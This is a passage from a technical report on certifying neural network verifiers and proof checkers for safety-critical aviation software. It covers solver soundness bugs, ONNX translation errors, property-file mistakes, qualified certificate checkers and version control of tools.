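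*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* reports that Gurobi could return "infeasible" on problems where counterexamples were expected. Marabou might have given Gurobi bounds that were too tight, or constraints that excluded some of the network's real behaviour, in which case "infeasible" was the correct answer to the problem Gurobi received. Gurobi's tolerances or a bug in its code could also have caused the error. Each cause would need a different fix, and Marabou's developers were still investigating when the report appeared.

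Zhou and colleagues later found false verdicts in the 2023 version, all on vision transformers or a network with tanh activations, which Marabou's own search doesn't support either. This pattern is consistent with a fault in the connection to Gurobi but doesn't prove one. Marabou can't produce proof certificates for softmax, bilinear operations or tanh, so its proof checker could not have caught the errors.

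Identifying the faulty version takes some care. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) gives the same code identifier for Marabou as the 2023 report. Yet Zhou and colleagues found the two versions behaved differently, so the later report probably repeats an old identifier. Anyone compiling a qualification record would have to establish which code actually ran.

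### Exact solvers and MILP certificates

An exact MILP solver uses fractions wherever rounding could affect the answer. The open-source solver SCIP has an exact mode, which uses floating-point arithmetic to guide the search but confirms exactly any result that the answer depends on. It can also write a certificate in the VIPR format for a separate program to check.

A VIPR certificate is a list of constraints, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. The checker can add multiples of constraints together, as in Marabou's certificates. If a must be a whole number, the checker can also derive a ≥ 1 from 2a ≥ 1. When the solver splits a problem into a ≤ 0 and a ≥ 1, the certificate must derive the same conclusion in both cases before the checker accepts that conclusion for the whole problem.

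Exact solving is usually much slower than ordinary solving, partly because the numbers grow. Adding 1/3 and 1/7 gives 10/21, and the denominators usually get longer with each step. Solving 1,000 linear equations with 24-bit whole-number coefficients can produce numbers of up to about 29,000 bits, while an ordinary solver uses 64 bits per number. Certificates for long searches can also fill gigabytes. Exact solving is realistic for small networks, but less so for a network with up to 50,000 neurons.

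It takes less work to have the verifier do the splitting and use the solver only for linear problems. When a linear problem has no solution, Gurobi can return the multipliers that prove it. The verifier can check these multipliers in exact arithmetic, whatever tolerances Gurobi used to find them, and return "unknown" if the check fails. This doesn't work when Gurobi runs the whole MILP search, because it doesn't supply a certificate for all the cases it ruled out.

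### Safety-certified GPU software

Nvidia's licence agreement for the CUDA toolkit states that the company hasn't tested or certified the software for use in the design or operation of systems whose failure could endanger life, and names avionics as an example. This disclaimer doesn't rule out qualification, but the applicant has to supply the evidence.

Some GPU software does come with safety evidence, for use inside the finished product. Nvidia's DriveOS runs on computers in cars and includes a version of TensorRT, which runs trained networks. In January 2025 Nvidia announced that DriveOS 6.0 would conform to ISO 26262 up to ASIL D once its certification was released. For aircraft, CoreAVI has sold GPU drivers with DO-178C evidence up to level A. Vulkan SC, a standard interface for safety-critical graphics and computing published in 2022, requires developers to compile GPU programs in advance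 rather than during operation.

A certificate for these products doesn't extend to PyTorch or the CUDA toolkit on an engineer's workstation. Moving a verifier onto them would also be difficult, because α,β-CROWN changes its calculations as the search proceeds and needs gradients to improve its bounds, whereas software in a car repeats the same fixed calculation for every camera image. The average pooling bug was in auto_LiRPA, so even a fully certified GPU would not have prevented it.

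Certified software in the car can also make the network that runs differ more from the one that engineers verify. When TensorRT prepares a network, it can merge layers and choose lower-precision arithmetic, so the car may not perform the calculation specified in the ONNX file that the verifier read.

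## Model translation through ONNX and parsers

Engineers train the runway network in PyTorch or a similar library, and an exporter writes it to an ONNX file. The verifier reads this file and builds its own version of the network, such as the equations and ReLUs that Marabou searches. Another program turns the network into code for the aircraft. The verifier proves a property only of its own version, so if any of these translations changes what the network computes, even a correct proof may not apply to the network on the aircraft.

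### Two routes to the aircraft

The aircraft's code can come from the ONNX file or directly from the training library. If the exporter gets a layer wrong and the code comes from the same ONNX file the verifier uses, the code contains the same error. The proof then still applies to the network that flies, and accuracy tests will probably reveal the error. If the code comes directly from the training library, only the verifier receives the faulty version, so tests of the aircraft's software don't reveal the error, and the proof applies to a different network from the one that flies.

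According to Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, the draft of ED-324 puts an unambiguous description of the model between training and implementation. They use ONNX for this description. The tool that exports the model to ONNX can then introduce an error into the airborne software. Unless somebody verifies the exporter's output, criterion 1 in DO-178C's table would apply, and the exporter would need TQL-3 at level C.

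### What can change on the way

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) divides an exporter's work into five stages: loading the model, replacing each operation with ONNX equivalents, simplifying the result, writing the file and checking it.

Loading a PyTorch model often involves *tracing*, in which the exporter runs the model on an example input and records the operations. Suppose the runway model brightens any image whose average brightness is below 0.2. If the example image shows daylight, the exporter doesn't record the brightening step, so the verifier's results for dusk images apply to a network that never brightens them.

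| What can change | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator version | A reader applies the current rule for an operation to a file that uses an older one |
| Padding | A layer needs one extra column of zeros, and the reader adds it on the left instead of the right |
| Normalisation | The exporter merges a normalisation step into the previous layer with the wrong constant |
| Number format | A 16-bit format stores the weight 0.1234567 as about 0.12347 |
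| Input layout | The reader swaps the rows and columns of the image |
| Input scaling | The exported model leaves out a step that the camera software performs |
| Output convention | The property assumes that the highest score wins, but in ACAS Xu the lowest does |

The position of padding can change a layer's output considerably. For example, a layer might add up three neighbouring inputs at a time and move two places between sums. For the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, the sums are 6 and 7 if a zero is added on the right, but 3 and 9 if it is added on the left.

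A normalisation error can be harder to notice. Batch normalisation divides each value by √(σ² + c), where σ² is a variance measured during training and c is a small constant. The default for c is 0.001 in Keras and 0.00001 in ONNX. If a translator used the ONNX default for a Keras model, a value with variance 1 would grow by only 0.05%, but one with variance 0.001 would grow by 41%.

ONNX publishes its operations in numbered *operator sets*. Jajal and colleagues counted 18 sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. According to ONNX's slides on operators, one update gave RoiAlign, which crops part of an image's features, a setting to correct a half-pixel error. A parser that applies the new default to an old file would shift every crop. Jajal and colleagues expected larger updates to cause more exporter failures, but found only a weak correlation between the two.

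### A missing scaling step

The runway camera gives each pixel a whole number *p* from 0 to 255. Suppose the training program converts it to

x = (p/255 − 0.5) / 0.25,

which runs from −2 to 2. The requirement is that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five grey levels.

If the exported model includes the scaling step and takes brightness from 0 to 1 as its input, an engineer can write the limit as 0.02 in the property file. If the exporter receives only the network, the inputs in the ONNX file are the scaled values x, and the correct limit is 0.02/0.25 = 0.08.

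| Limit in the property file | Region if the model includes scaling | Region if the model leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | ±5.1 grey levels | ±1.3 grey levels |
| 0.08 | ±20.4 grey levels | ±5.1 grey levels |

An engineer who writes 0.02 for the model without scaling gets a proof that covers changes of only one grey level. A counterexample that changes the pixels by three levels lies outside the verified region, so the "verified" verdict is correct but doesn't support the requirement. The opposite mistake, writing 0.08 for the model with scaling, makes the region too large. Some proofs then fail, but the mistake can't produce a false claim.

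Engineers might also forget to scale the reference image. The network would then receive a washed-out picture and probably mislabel many of the 1,000 images, which somebody would notice. If they scale the image but not the limit, every reference image keeps its correct label, so the error is much harder to notice.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between real quantities and a network's inputs the *embedding gap*. The simplest way to close it here is to export the scaling step as the network's first layer. Scaling takes only a multiplication and an addition, so any verifier can handle it, and engineers can then write the limits in the camera's own units. ONNX's slides on preprocessing show that developers have already built an ONNX model that prepares images for a well-known network. Cordeiro and colleagues also describe Vehicle, a specification language in which engineers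 define the scaling as part of the property, so that a compiler can produce the verifier's query.

### Documented translation errors

Jajal and colleagues studied 200 resolved bug reports, half about PyTorch's ONNX exporter and half about TensorFlow's. In 112 the exporter crashed, which alerts the user to the problem. In 65 it produced a model that looked valid but computed different results from the original. About three quarters of the failures arose when the exporter replaced operations with ONNX equivalents. Examples include incorrect data reshaping and an incorrect simplification by the TensorFlow exporter, and a PyTorch model whose prediction changed after export.

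Bug reports don't show how often exports go wrong, so the team also exported public models and randomly generated networks, and compared each export's outputs with the original model's. They differed in 20 of the 2,593 public exports that ran, and in 320 of the 1,244 generated ones.

These counts probably overstate the number of real errors. The team treated any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as a failure, but 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding in the last digit is enough to fail the test. Even so, 312 of the 320 generated networks that differed contained a sequence of operations that never appeared in a correct export, which suggests that particular combinations cause errors. The exporters' own tests covered very few of the sequences found in these networks. The runway network uses common layers in a common order, so its export is less likely to go wrong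 than that of an unusual design.

A verifier can also interpret an ONNX file in a nonstandard way. This may explain why some tools in the 2025 competition reported outputs that differed from ONNX Runtime's, but Kaulen and colleagues don't give the cause, which could also be rounding or a mistake in writing the result. A "verified" verdict comes with no outputs to compare, so this kind of check wouldn't reveal a misread file.

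### Mistakes in the property file

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the verifier returns "verified" if no input fits the description. Engineers therefore have to write the negation of the property they want to prove.

For robustness, a counterexample is an input for which at least one wrong class scores as high as the right one or higher. If an engineer joins the comparisons with "and" instead of "or", the description covers only inputs for which every wrong class does so. If the right class scores 2 and the two wrong classes score 3 and 1, the network has mislabelled the image, but the input doesn't fit the faulty description. The verifier can therefore correctly report that no input fits the description, even though the network makes this error.

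Each runway image has 4,096 pixels with two limits each, so 1,000 of these files contain about 8.2 million limits, too many to check by eye. A script would write the files, and one error in it could affect them all. Reviewers could check the script, then convert the limits in a sample of files back into images and grey levels.

### VNN-LIB 2.0 and the safety-related profile

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB is widely used, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists serious faults in it. Version 1.0 has no formal grammar, so verifiers accept incompatible variants. It has no number types, so users can't specify whether a proof should hold for exact or 32-bit arithmetic. It also allows only one network per file, so to compare two networks, engineers merge them into one ONNX model, which neither product runs.

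Defining the property language properly is difficult because each property refers to an ONNX model, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its models compute. When Cordeiro and colleagues checked in September 2024, the ONNX documentation for convolution described the calculation in one sentence, which named the data and the filter as inputs but gave no formula. Other entries referred readers to libraries such as PyTorch for details.

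VNN-LIB 2.0 separates the meaning of a query from the meaning of the model format. Roy and colleagues define a *network theory*, a list of what a model format must supply: its number types, the function that each model computes, and the rules for arithmetic and comparison. They then define every VNN-LIB query in terms of that list, and have formalised the standard in the theorem prover Agda. A new release of ONNX therefore needs a new network theory but not a new version of VNN-LIB. The definition is precise, but it doesn't determine what a particular ONNX convolution means until somebody supplies the network theory for ONNX.

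The new files declare the shape and number type of every input and output. A special type, *real*, indicates that the verifier may treat the network's arithmetic as exact and that the result may not hold for the running network. An assessor can therefore see which claim the engineers asked the tool to prove.

Some errors would still pass these checks. Version 2.0 matches the inputs in the query to those in the model by their order, not their names. If a new export swapped two inputs of the same shape and type, such as the speeds of two aircraft, the query would remain valid but its limits would apply to the wrong inputs. The query also deliberately doesn't identify a particular model file, so that engineers can reuse it after a new export.

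An ONNX working group formed in 2024 is trying to supply the missing definitions for a subset of operations suited to safety-critical systems, in a project called SONNX. Jenn presented the project's objectives, methods and initial results in *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 conference. According to Roy and colleagues, the group has not announced a release date.

*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, shows what the definitions could look like. It is the code for a paper submitted to a 2026 symposium, and it describes each operation in words, in mathematics and by example. It then defines the operation formally in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct, and includes a second version that works on C data structures. The developers prove that this version matches the mathematical one and extract C code from it. The only complete network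 they specify is a logistic regression, which is far simpler than the runway network.

### A valid certificate for the wrong network

The earlier two-neuron network, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 0.5], violates the property that its output is at most 0.8. If the verifier's parser drops the second neuron's output weight, the equation r₁ + r₂ − y = 0 becomes r₁ − y = 0.

A counterexample needs y to be at least 0.8, but r₁ can't exceed 0.5, so the left-hand side is at most 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and can't equal 0. This is a valid certificate for the equations the parser produced, and a checker given those equations will accept it, even in exact arithmetic. But the real network outputs 1 at x = −1, which is above 0.8.

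The checker can catch this error only if it builds the equations itself from the ONNX and VNN-LIB files. It then needs its own reader, which becomes part of the program that the project has to trust. The runway network uses only a few of the 154 ONNX operations that Jajal and colleagues counted, so the reader can be fairly small and should reject all other operations.

### Connecting the proof to the delivered network

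A formally specified parser is the strongest protection against misreading the file. A project could build one from definitions like those in Why3 and use it for both the checker and the aircraft's code generator. The project would still have to trust the C compiler and the tools that prove and extract the code. The parser would also reproduce any mistake the exporter made.

Projects can already catch mistakes at every stage by comparing outputs. ONNX provides a tool that validates files against its specification, but a valid file can still contain the wrong weights. Engineers should run the same images through the training library, ONNX Runtime, the verifier and the aircraft's computer. For the verifier, they can set each input's lower and upper limits to that input's value in the image. The input region then contains only that image, and the verifier's limits on the output should match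 ONNX Runtime's result except for rounding.

Wrong padding or swapped inputs will usually show up on the first few test images, but other errors appear only on certain inputs. For example, if a ReLU outputs zero on every test image, a small mistake in its weights may not affect the output, so engineers should look for images that activate each neuron. They should also test dark images and points near the corners of the verified regions.

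Engineers must decide how much the output of the aircraft's version of a network may differ from that of the trained version. Valot and colleagues derive this limit from the requirement. Suppose a network that estimates landing distance must be within 10 metres of the right answer on every test case, and the trained version is within 8. The aircraft's version then meets the requirement if its estimates differ from the trained version's by at most 2 metres on those cases. For a robustness proof, the limit must hold throughout the region the proof covers, so comparing the two versions on test images isn't enough. The project also needs a calculated safety margin of the kind used for rounding errors.

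A project could also work backwards from the deployed code. Software verifiers can't yet handle a C program of this size, but engineers could extract the weights and layer sequence from the finished program, rebuild the network and compare it with the ONNX file. This would reveal outdated weights or a layer that the code generator changed. It is practical when the C code stores its weights in plain arrays, but much harder when a closed program such as TensorRT has merged and rearranged the layers. The program that rebuilds the network could also contain errors, though these would more often cause a false alarm than hide a real difference.

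Finally, the project must record which files each verdict applies to. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight gives a different code. The record for each of the 820 proofs should contain hashes of the ONNX file, the property file and any certificate, along with the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB. The build record for the aircraft's software should contain the same ONNX hash. Some ONNX models store their weights in separate files. Those files need hashes too, because the weights can change while the main file stays the same.

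Hashes prevent a project from verifying one version of the network and delivering another, which is an easy mistake when engineers retrain it several times. Hashes don't show that the verifier and the aircraft's code generator interpret the file the same way, so the project still has to compare their outputs.

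## Whether a qualified checker can stand in for a qualified verifier

A proof checker that reads the ONNX file itself can be small and exact, and it can catch many of the verifier's errors in reading that file. Using one saves qualification work only if the authority accepts a qualified checker in place of a qualified verifier. An aviation rule seems to allow this, and developers have already paired checkers with other complex tools.

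### The rule about verified output

An applicant has to qualify a tool only if nobody verifies its output. For tools that can miss an error but can't insert one, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) adds that the independent verification must include "confirmation of the activity the tool is eliminating, reducing, or automating".

The output of most verification tools is hard to check independently. If a tool reports that 10,000 lines of code obey the coding standard, someone can confirm the report only by reading the code again, so the tool has saved no work. A neural network verifier that returns only "verified" has the same problem. If it also produces a proof certificate, a separate checker can use it to confirm the result for every input in the region without repeating the verifier's search.

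An applicant could also argue that the checker performs the robustness check and the verifier only supplies candidate proofs. A bad candidate wastes time but can't establish a false result unless the checker is also wrong. On this argument, the verifier needs no qualification because it plays no part in showing compliance.

Lawford observes that, read literally, ISO 26262 and DO-330 don't require two tools that solve the same problem to be qualified if the project compares their outputs. Pothon rejects this when neither tool is qualified. Using a qualified checker avoids the dispute because the project has separate evidence that the checker works.

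### Applying FAQ D.7 to a checker

FAQ D.7 in DO-330 covers a qualified tool that verifies the output of an unqualified one. It raises the questions of which objectives the qualified tool can cover and whether both tools could make the same error. Pothon adds that the tools must not be able to interfere with each other.

Coverage is the main difficulty for code generators. Source code has to comply with its requirements and architecture, follow the coding standard and be traceable, among other things, and a single checker can rarely confirm all of this. Pothon reports that the approach has worked for generators of configuration files and databases, where people can define exactly what even a huge file should contain. A proof certificate is more like a configuration file than source code. It may have millions of leaves but only a few kinds of step, each with a simple test. The checker also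 has to determine only whether the property holds throughout the region.

A certificate checker should usually meet the condition on common errors through its different technical approach, since the verifier searches for a proof and the checker only checks the arithmetic. Shared code could undo this. Marabou's first checker is part of Marabou, so one faulty routine could affect both the verifier and the checker. The later checker in Imandra is a separate program in another language, although some of the same people worked on both tools. The FAQ doesn't require a different organisation to develop the checker, but an assessor would have less to question with Carcara, which comes from another group.

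DO-330 defines *protection* as a mechanism that prevents one tool function from adversely affecting another. A checker has to read the verifier's certificate, so the two can't be completely separate. The project can run the checker on a separate machine, with separate copies of the ONNX and property files, so that the certificate is the only file the checker receives from the verifier. If a malformed certificate crashes the checker, the project has to treat the crash as a rejection.

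### The Kind 2 proof checker

Besides preparing a qualification package for the model checker Kind 2, the team led by Rockwell Collins studied whether it could qualify a proof checker instead. Kind 2 analyses control programs, which run in repeated steps, so its proofs have to cover every step of every possible run. As described by Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, a certificate consists of a number k and a formula φ that together give a proof by induction:

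- φ holds for the first k steps of every run.
- Whenever φ holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step.
- φ implies the property.

One of their examples is a program with inputs a and b that outputs 1 at the first step and, at each later step, the larger of its previous output and a + b. The property is that the output is positive whenever both inputs are. Here k = 1 and φ is the property itself. The first output, 1, is positive, and every later output is at least a + b, which is positive if a and b are.

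The SMT solver CVC4 writes a proof of each of the three facts. The LFSC checker, a much smaller program, then confirms these proofs, so the project doesn't have to trust Kind 2's search or CVC4.

Kind 2 also has to translate the control program into logical formulas before it can prove anything. To check this step, the team translated the same program with JKind, a model checker that other developers wrote in a different programming language. Kind 2 then proved that the two translations, given the same inputs, always agree on whether the property holds. This proof also has a certificate. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the translation is right, because both tools could make the same mistake.

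The team tried the method on academic and industrial problems that Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. It produced and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of them, and a full proof that included the translation for about 60%. Most of the failures came from CVC4, which couldn't yet write proofs for all of its reasoning. The whole process took up to about ten times as long as proving the property alone.

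Checking a certificate can be slow even when it succeeds. *Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools* (Tinelli, 2015) gives early timings for three of the slowest models. An SMT solver took 2.5 to 3.2 times as long to check each certificate as Kind 2 took to prove the property, and the longest check took almost three hours.

### What the Kind 2 study leaves to trust

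According to Mebsout and Tinelli, a user still has to trust 5,300 lines of C++ in the LFSC checker, 444 lines of proof rules, and the assumption that Kind 2 and JKind share no defect that the comparison would miss. The checker and proof rules contain far less code than a model checker and an SMT solver.

However, one of the rules let CVC4 derive any formula. CVC4 used it to fill gaps where it couldn't yet write a real proof, and the team expected to phase it out. According to *Proof Certificates*, a page in Kind 2's current documentation, proofs still contain such gaps by default. An option makes the gaps smaller, but it probably increases their number and makes the proofs orders of magnitude larger.

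According to the documentation, the LFSC checker still returns the code for success if Kind 2 produces a proof of the property but not of the translation. The only difference is that it prints "success" once instead of three times. An automated script that checked only the return code would therefore accept a result without a proof of the translation.

The team concluded that a project could feasibly check Kind 2's output with a qualified checker instead of qualifying Kind 2. Tinelli had claimed more modestly in 2015 that certificates can supplement ordinary qualification and partly address some of DO-330's objectives. The holes make Tinelli's claim easier to defend, because a checker could pass every qualification test and still accept a worthless proof if its requirements permit a rule that proves anything.

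### Research demonstrations and real projects

The Kind 2 work was a simulated qualification. It shows that a team can build the tools and prepare the evidence, but no aircraft depended on the result.

Direct qualification has a precedent in Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver with about 10,000 lines of code. Tinelli describes how it was qualified for Airbus to use in verifying C code for the A350. The qualification package described the qualified parts in 65 pages and had about 600 tests. Unqualified features were switched off, and the work took two or three person-months. Tinelli considers the same process infeasible for the leading SMT solvers, which have 100,000 to 250,000 lines. A neural network verifier with 20,000 lines is closer to Alt-Ergo, so its size doesn't rule out direct qualification, although it also depends on PyTorch and CUDA, which add far more code.

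*ASTERIOS Checker* describes a commercial example of the checker approach in avionics. ASTERIOS is a system for designing real-time applications and generating their code. Its developers check its output with a separate tool, ASTERIOS Checker, which they describe as qualified under DO-330. They argue that this lets customers use a fairly complex code generator even for software at the highest level of certification. This is the developers' account of a strategy they advocate, so it is weaker evidence than an authority's approval of a particular aircraft. Generated code also differs from a verifier's certificate in that engineers can read and test the code, whereas nobody can review a certificate with a million leaves by hand.

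Mebsout and Tinelli mention that Prover Technology and Systerel, two companies that work on railway signalling, had already compared independent translations in their proof tools. This shows that the technique has been used in industry, but not that an assessor accepted a proof checker under EN 50128 in place of evidence about the tool that produced the proof.

Under EN 50128, the checker would be a T2 tool, like the verifier. Lawford suspects that IEC 61508, which uses the same tool classes, may still require qualification when two tools check each other. A railway project should therefore expect to analyse how the verifier could fail, and present the checker as the measure that catches a false verdict.

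### Requirements for a neural network checker

Pothon advises applicants to base a checker's operational requirements on the credit they claim, and to word them in terms of the errors it must detect. For example, a code generator might be required to produce a certain piece of code for a certain model element. Its checker would then be required to detect an error if the code for that element is anything else. Pothon warns that the checker's requirements can be harder to write than the generator's.

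The table applies this advice to the runway project. Each test alters the valid certificate, which proves that the two-neuron network's output is at most 1.5, and the checker must reject the altered version.

| Possible error | Sample requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier misread the network | The checker shall build the equations from the ONNX file, not from the certificate. | Change the second neuron's output weight from 1 to 2 in the ONNX file |
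| The search lost a case | The checker shall reject a split that lacks either case of the ReLU. | Delete the second leaf |
| A leaf proves nothing | The checker shall reject a leaf whose sum can reach 0. | Lower the output limit from 1.5 to 1 |
| The proof has a hole | The checker shall reject any step that no permitted rule justifies. | Replace a lemma's proof with a "trust" step |
| The certificate is incomplete | The checker shall accept a certificate only after checking all of it. | Cut off the end of the file |

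Tests for a checker are much easier to produce than tests for a verifier, because they don't require training networks with hidden counterexamples, as SoundnessBench did. A checker doesn't search, so engineers can take a genuine certificate for the full-sized runway network, damage it in one place, and know that the checker must reject it. They can repeat this thousands of times with different kinds of damage. A theorem about the checker's code, like the one proved in Imandra, can cover every certificate, which these tests can't.

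The requirements also have to cover any helper programs. Pothon treats tools that earn credit only in combination as a collection, which the applicant qualifies as a whole. If one program turned the ONNX file into equations and Carcara checked the proof, the applicant would qualify the two together. An SMT solver used to settle rejected leaves would also belong to the collection, unless the checker confirmed its proofs.

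### Which level the checker would need

The level depends on the credit claimed, as it does for a verifier. The numbers in brackets are the objectives at each level.

| Use of the proofs | Verifier qualified alone | Checker qualified, verifier unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness check only | TQL-5 (14) | TQL-5 (14) |
| Noisy-image tests dropped, level A or B | TQL-4 (38) | TQL-4 (38) |
| Proved limits copied into a level A monitor | TQL-1 (76) | TQL-5 (14) |

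For the robustness check, the applicant has 14 objectives to meet whether it qualifies the checker or the verifier. None requires development records, so qualifying the smaller program, the checker, saves little paperwork. The benefit is mainly better evidence, because tests reveal more about a small program with a simple task than about a large one that searches.

Qualifying a checker instead of the verifier saves more effort at TQL-4. A checker with a few thousand lines of code could realistically be qualified at that level, but few research verifiers could.

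The qualification levels required for the verifier and the checker differ most when engineers copy the verifier's limits into a level A monitor, which would put the verifier at TQL-1. The checker only confirms the limits and can't insert an error into the monitor. By Pothon's analysis of code generators, the checker would need only TQL-5, provided the applicant claims credit only for verifying those limits. The certificate would have to prove every limit the monitor uses.

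### What a checker leaves uncovered

Tinelli lists nine things that users of an ordinary model checker have to trust, and five that remain when it produces certificates. With certificates, users no longer have to trust the model checker's algorithms, code, libraries or compiler. They still have to trust the logic, the description of the system and its properties, the certificate checker, and how that checker reads its files and people interpret its result. They also have to trust that the certificate is sufficient as a proof.

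For a neural network, the gaps are as follows:

| Not covered | What could go wrong | Other evidence the project needs |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into ONNX | The exporter changes a layer | Comparison with the trained network's outputs |
| The checker's own file reader | It puts padding on the wrong side | A second, independent reader |
| The property | The region is too small because of a scaling mistake | Review of the property files and the script that wrote them |
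| The deployed arithmetic | Rounding on the aircraft changes a label | A calculated safety margin |
| Inconclusive verdicts | One of the 150 undecided regions contains a counterexample | Tests, or a narrower operating domain |
| Inputs outside the regions | The camera records a scene unlike any reference image | Tests on representative data |

The Kind 2 team compared two translations, and the same method would be simpler to apply to the checker's file reader. Two readers could each list the layers and weights in the file, and a short program could compare the lists number by number. If both readers misread the same vague entry in the ONNX documentation, the lists would still match and the comparison would not reveal the error.

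A qualified verifier would leave the same gaps, so they are no reason to prefer it to a checker. But a project that relies on a checker can lose some of its proofs. The runway project could claim all 820 "verified" verdicts with a qualified verifier, but with a checker it could claim only those with a complete certificate that the checker accepts in time. In the PICID experiments, that was 88% of the verdicts. At the same rate, the runway project would keep about 722 proofs, too few for a plan that requires the property to hold in at least 80% of the 1,000 regions. The loss could be greater, because the runway network is much larger than the networks in those experiments.

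### The objection about wider credit

Even if the argument so far is right, a checker may not fully replace a qualified verifier. Pothon makes this point about code generators. Qualifying a generator can involve much the same work as some of the tests of the generated code, so the applicant may be able to claim credit for those tests. If the generator is unqualified and a tool checks its output, nobody has done that work. The applicant can then claim only the objectives for verifying the source code and must still run the tests.

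By the same reasoning, a checker qualified for the robustness check would earn credit for that check alone. The runway project couldn't drop its noisy-image tests just because the checker had accepted 820 proofs.

One reply is to qualify the checker for the wider claim. This still requires only TQL-5 at levels C and D, the only levels that will be open to neural networks at first. If levels A and B also open to them, the developers could qualify a small checker at TQL-4.

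Under Pothon's disputed reading of the rules for dissimilar tools, a project could also run two dissimilar checkers at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4. This would take less work than running two verifiers, because the project would need to search for each proof only once.

These replies address the qualification level, but the noisy-image tests also run the compiled software, perhaps on the aircraft's own computer. A certificate contains no evidence about the compiler or that computer, so even with a checker at TQL-4, the applicant would have to keep some of the tests or find other evidence for what they cover. The objection is therefore correct about these tests, whether the applicant uses a qualified checker or a qualified verifier.

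### Where authorities stand

Mebsout and Tinelli list the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA as funders of the Kind 2 study. The FAA's funding shows interest in the approach but doesn't commit the agency to accepting the results. The study concerned conventional control software rather than neural networks. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's explanation of the rule on verified output is informational and not official policy.

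EASA's 2026 paper on its approach to AI applies the same principle to AI-based tools, though not specifically to neural network verifiers.

An applicant would still have to persuade the authority that checking a certificate counts as full verification of a verdict. That case belongs in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which should also state that the project will treat a verdict as inconclusive if its certificate has any gap.

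## Version changes over a certification lifetime

Qualification evidence for a verifier or proof checker covers one version of the program, with particular settings, on a particular kind of machine. An aircraft can stay in service for decades, while a research verifier may change every few weeks. The project therefore needs a way to keep the qualified version running, or to move to a new one without repeating all the qualification work.

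### Why qualification belongs to a version

The auto_LiRPA library had the same name before and after its developers fixed the average pooling bug, but only the fixed version computed correct bounds for every average pooling layer. A late change can also break working code. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, returned invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in the code that processes them.

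Settings and hardware matter as much as the code. PyRAT finished third in both 2025 and 2026, but its team moved it from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU. In its 2026 description, the team claims floating-point soundness only on CPUs, so an applicant who had qualified the 2025 set-up couldn't assume that the evidence covered the 2026 one.

Pothon describes how DO-330 treats a tool that somebody has already qualified:

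- If nothing has changed, a new project can reuse the qualification. It must need the same TQL or a lower one, and keep the same version, data, operational requirements and environment.
- If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the developer's test environment still represents the one where the tool will run. The applicant must also analyse the effect on its own tests and validation.
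- If the tool has changed, an impact analysis must identify which verification work to repeat.

Even an unchanged tool needs an entry in each new project's Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. Pothon suggests packaging user-specific data separately from the rest. The runway project could keep its tests of convolutional layers in one package and its limits on image size in another, so a later project could reuse the tests.

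At TQL-5 the applicant usually has no design records that link a code change to particular requirements, so the safest response to a new release is to rerun every test. This takes little effort if the tests are scripted. At TQL-4 the applicant can use the design records to narrow the analysis, but someone must review every requirement and part of the design that changed.

ISO 26262 also ties its evidence to a tool's version, configuration, use cases and environment, all of which a project must name when it plans its use of the tool. If another team classified or qualified the tool earlier, the project must confirm that the result is valid for its own use. The standard doesn't set out separate procedures for a new workstation and a new release, so the project has to decide how much validation to repeat.

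### How fast the parts change

Freezing α,β-CROWN also means freezing the software it depends on. Ecosyste.ms' *alpha-beta-CROWN* dates the verifier's public repository to June 2021. The code for *β-CROWN*, an earlier verifier since merged into α,β-CROWN, used PyTorch 1.8. A later version of the bounding library, *auto_LiRPA*, required PyTorch 1.11 or newer, and PyTorch 1.11 was released only a year after 1.8.

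| Component | Some releases | Problem for a frozen verifier |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Public since 2021, new methods in most years | It misses later bug fixes |
| Marabou | First published in 2019, version 2.0 in 2024 | A newer version may drop a feature, as the 2024 one did with vision transformers |
| PyTorch | 1.8 in March 2021, 2.0 in March 2023, 2.8 in August 2025 | The old version may not run on a new GPU |
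| CUDA | 11 in 2020, 12 in 2022, 13 in 2025 | A newer version may not run on the old GPU |
| ONNX operator sets | Set 18 in December 2022, set 24 in August 2025 | The verifier may not read newly exported files |

CUDA 13 dropped support for the GPU generation that includes Nvidia's V100, about eight years after the V100 was released. The VNN-COMP organisers still offered V100 machines in 2026, but no team chose one.

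Property file formats change too. Ladner and colleagues report that every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0, and that the organisers hope to use only 2.0 from 2027. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track already have no 1.0 version. A company whose verifier reads only 1.0 would have to keep writing its properties in that format.

### Competition versions and tuned settings

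α,β-CROWN's team competes with a separate version of the tool, so an applicant who freezes the main version can't assume that the competition results apply to it. If the applicant freezes the competition version instead, the results would apply, but the developers may never fix that version's bugs.

Many teams also adjust their tools' settings to the problem. Agate's developer, for example, reduced the number of cases processed together on benchmarks with large models. The runway project should divide these settings into those that can affect soundness and those that affect only speed or memory. Engineers could then change the time limit freely, since stopping early should never produce a "verified" verdict, but use only the splitting methods that the project's tests cover.

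Wrappers add to the versions a project must record. For example, MathWorks offers a support package that runs α,β-CROWN from MATLAB. A project that used it would have to keep the releases of MATLAB and the package fixed, as well as that of the verifier.

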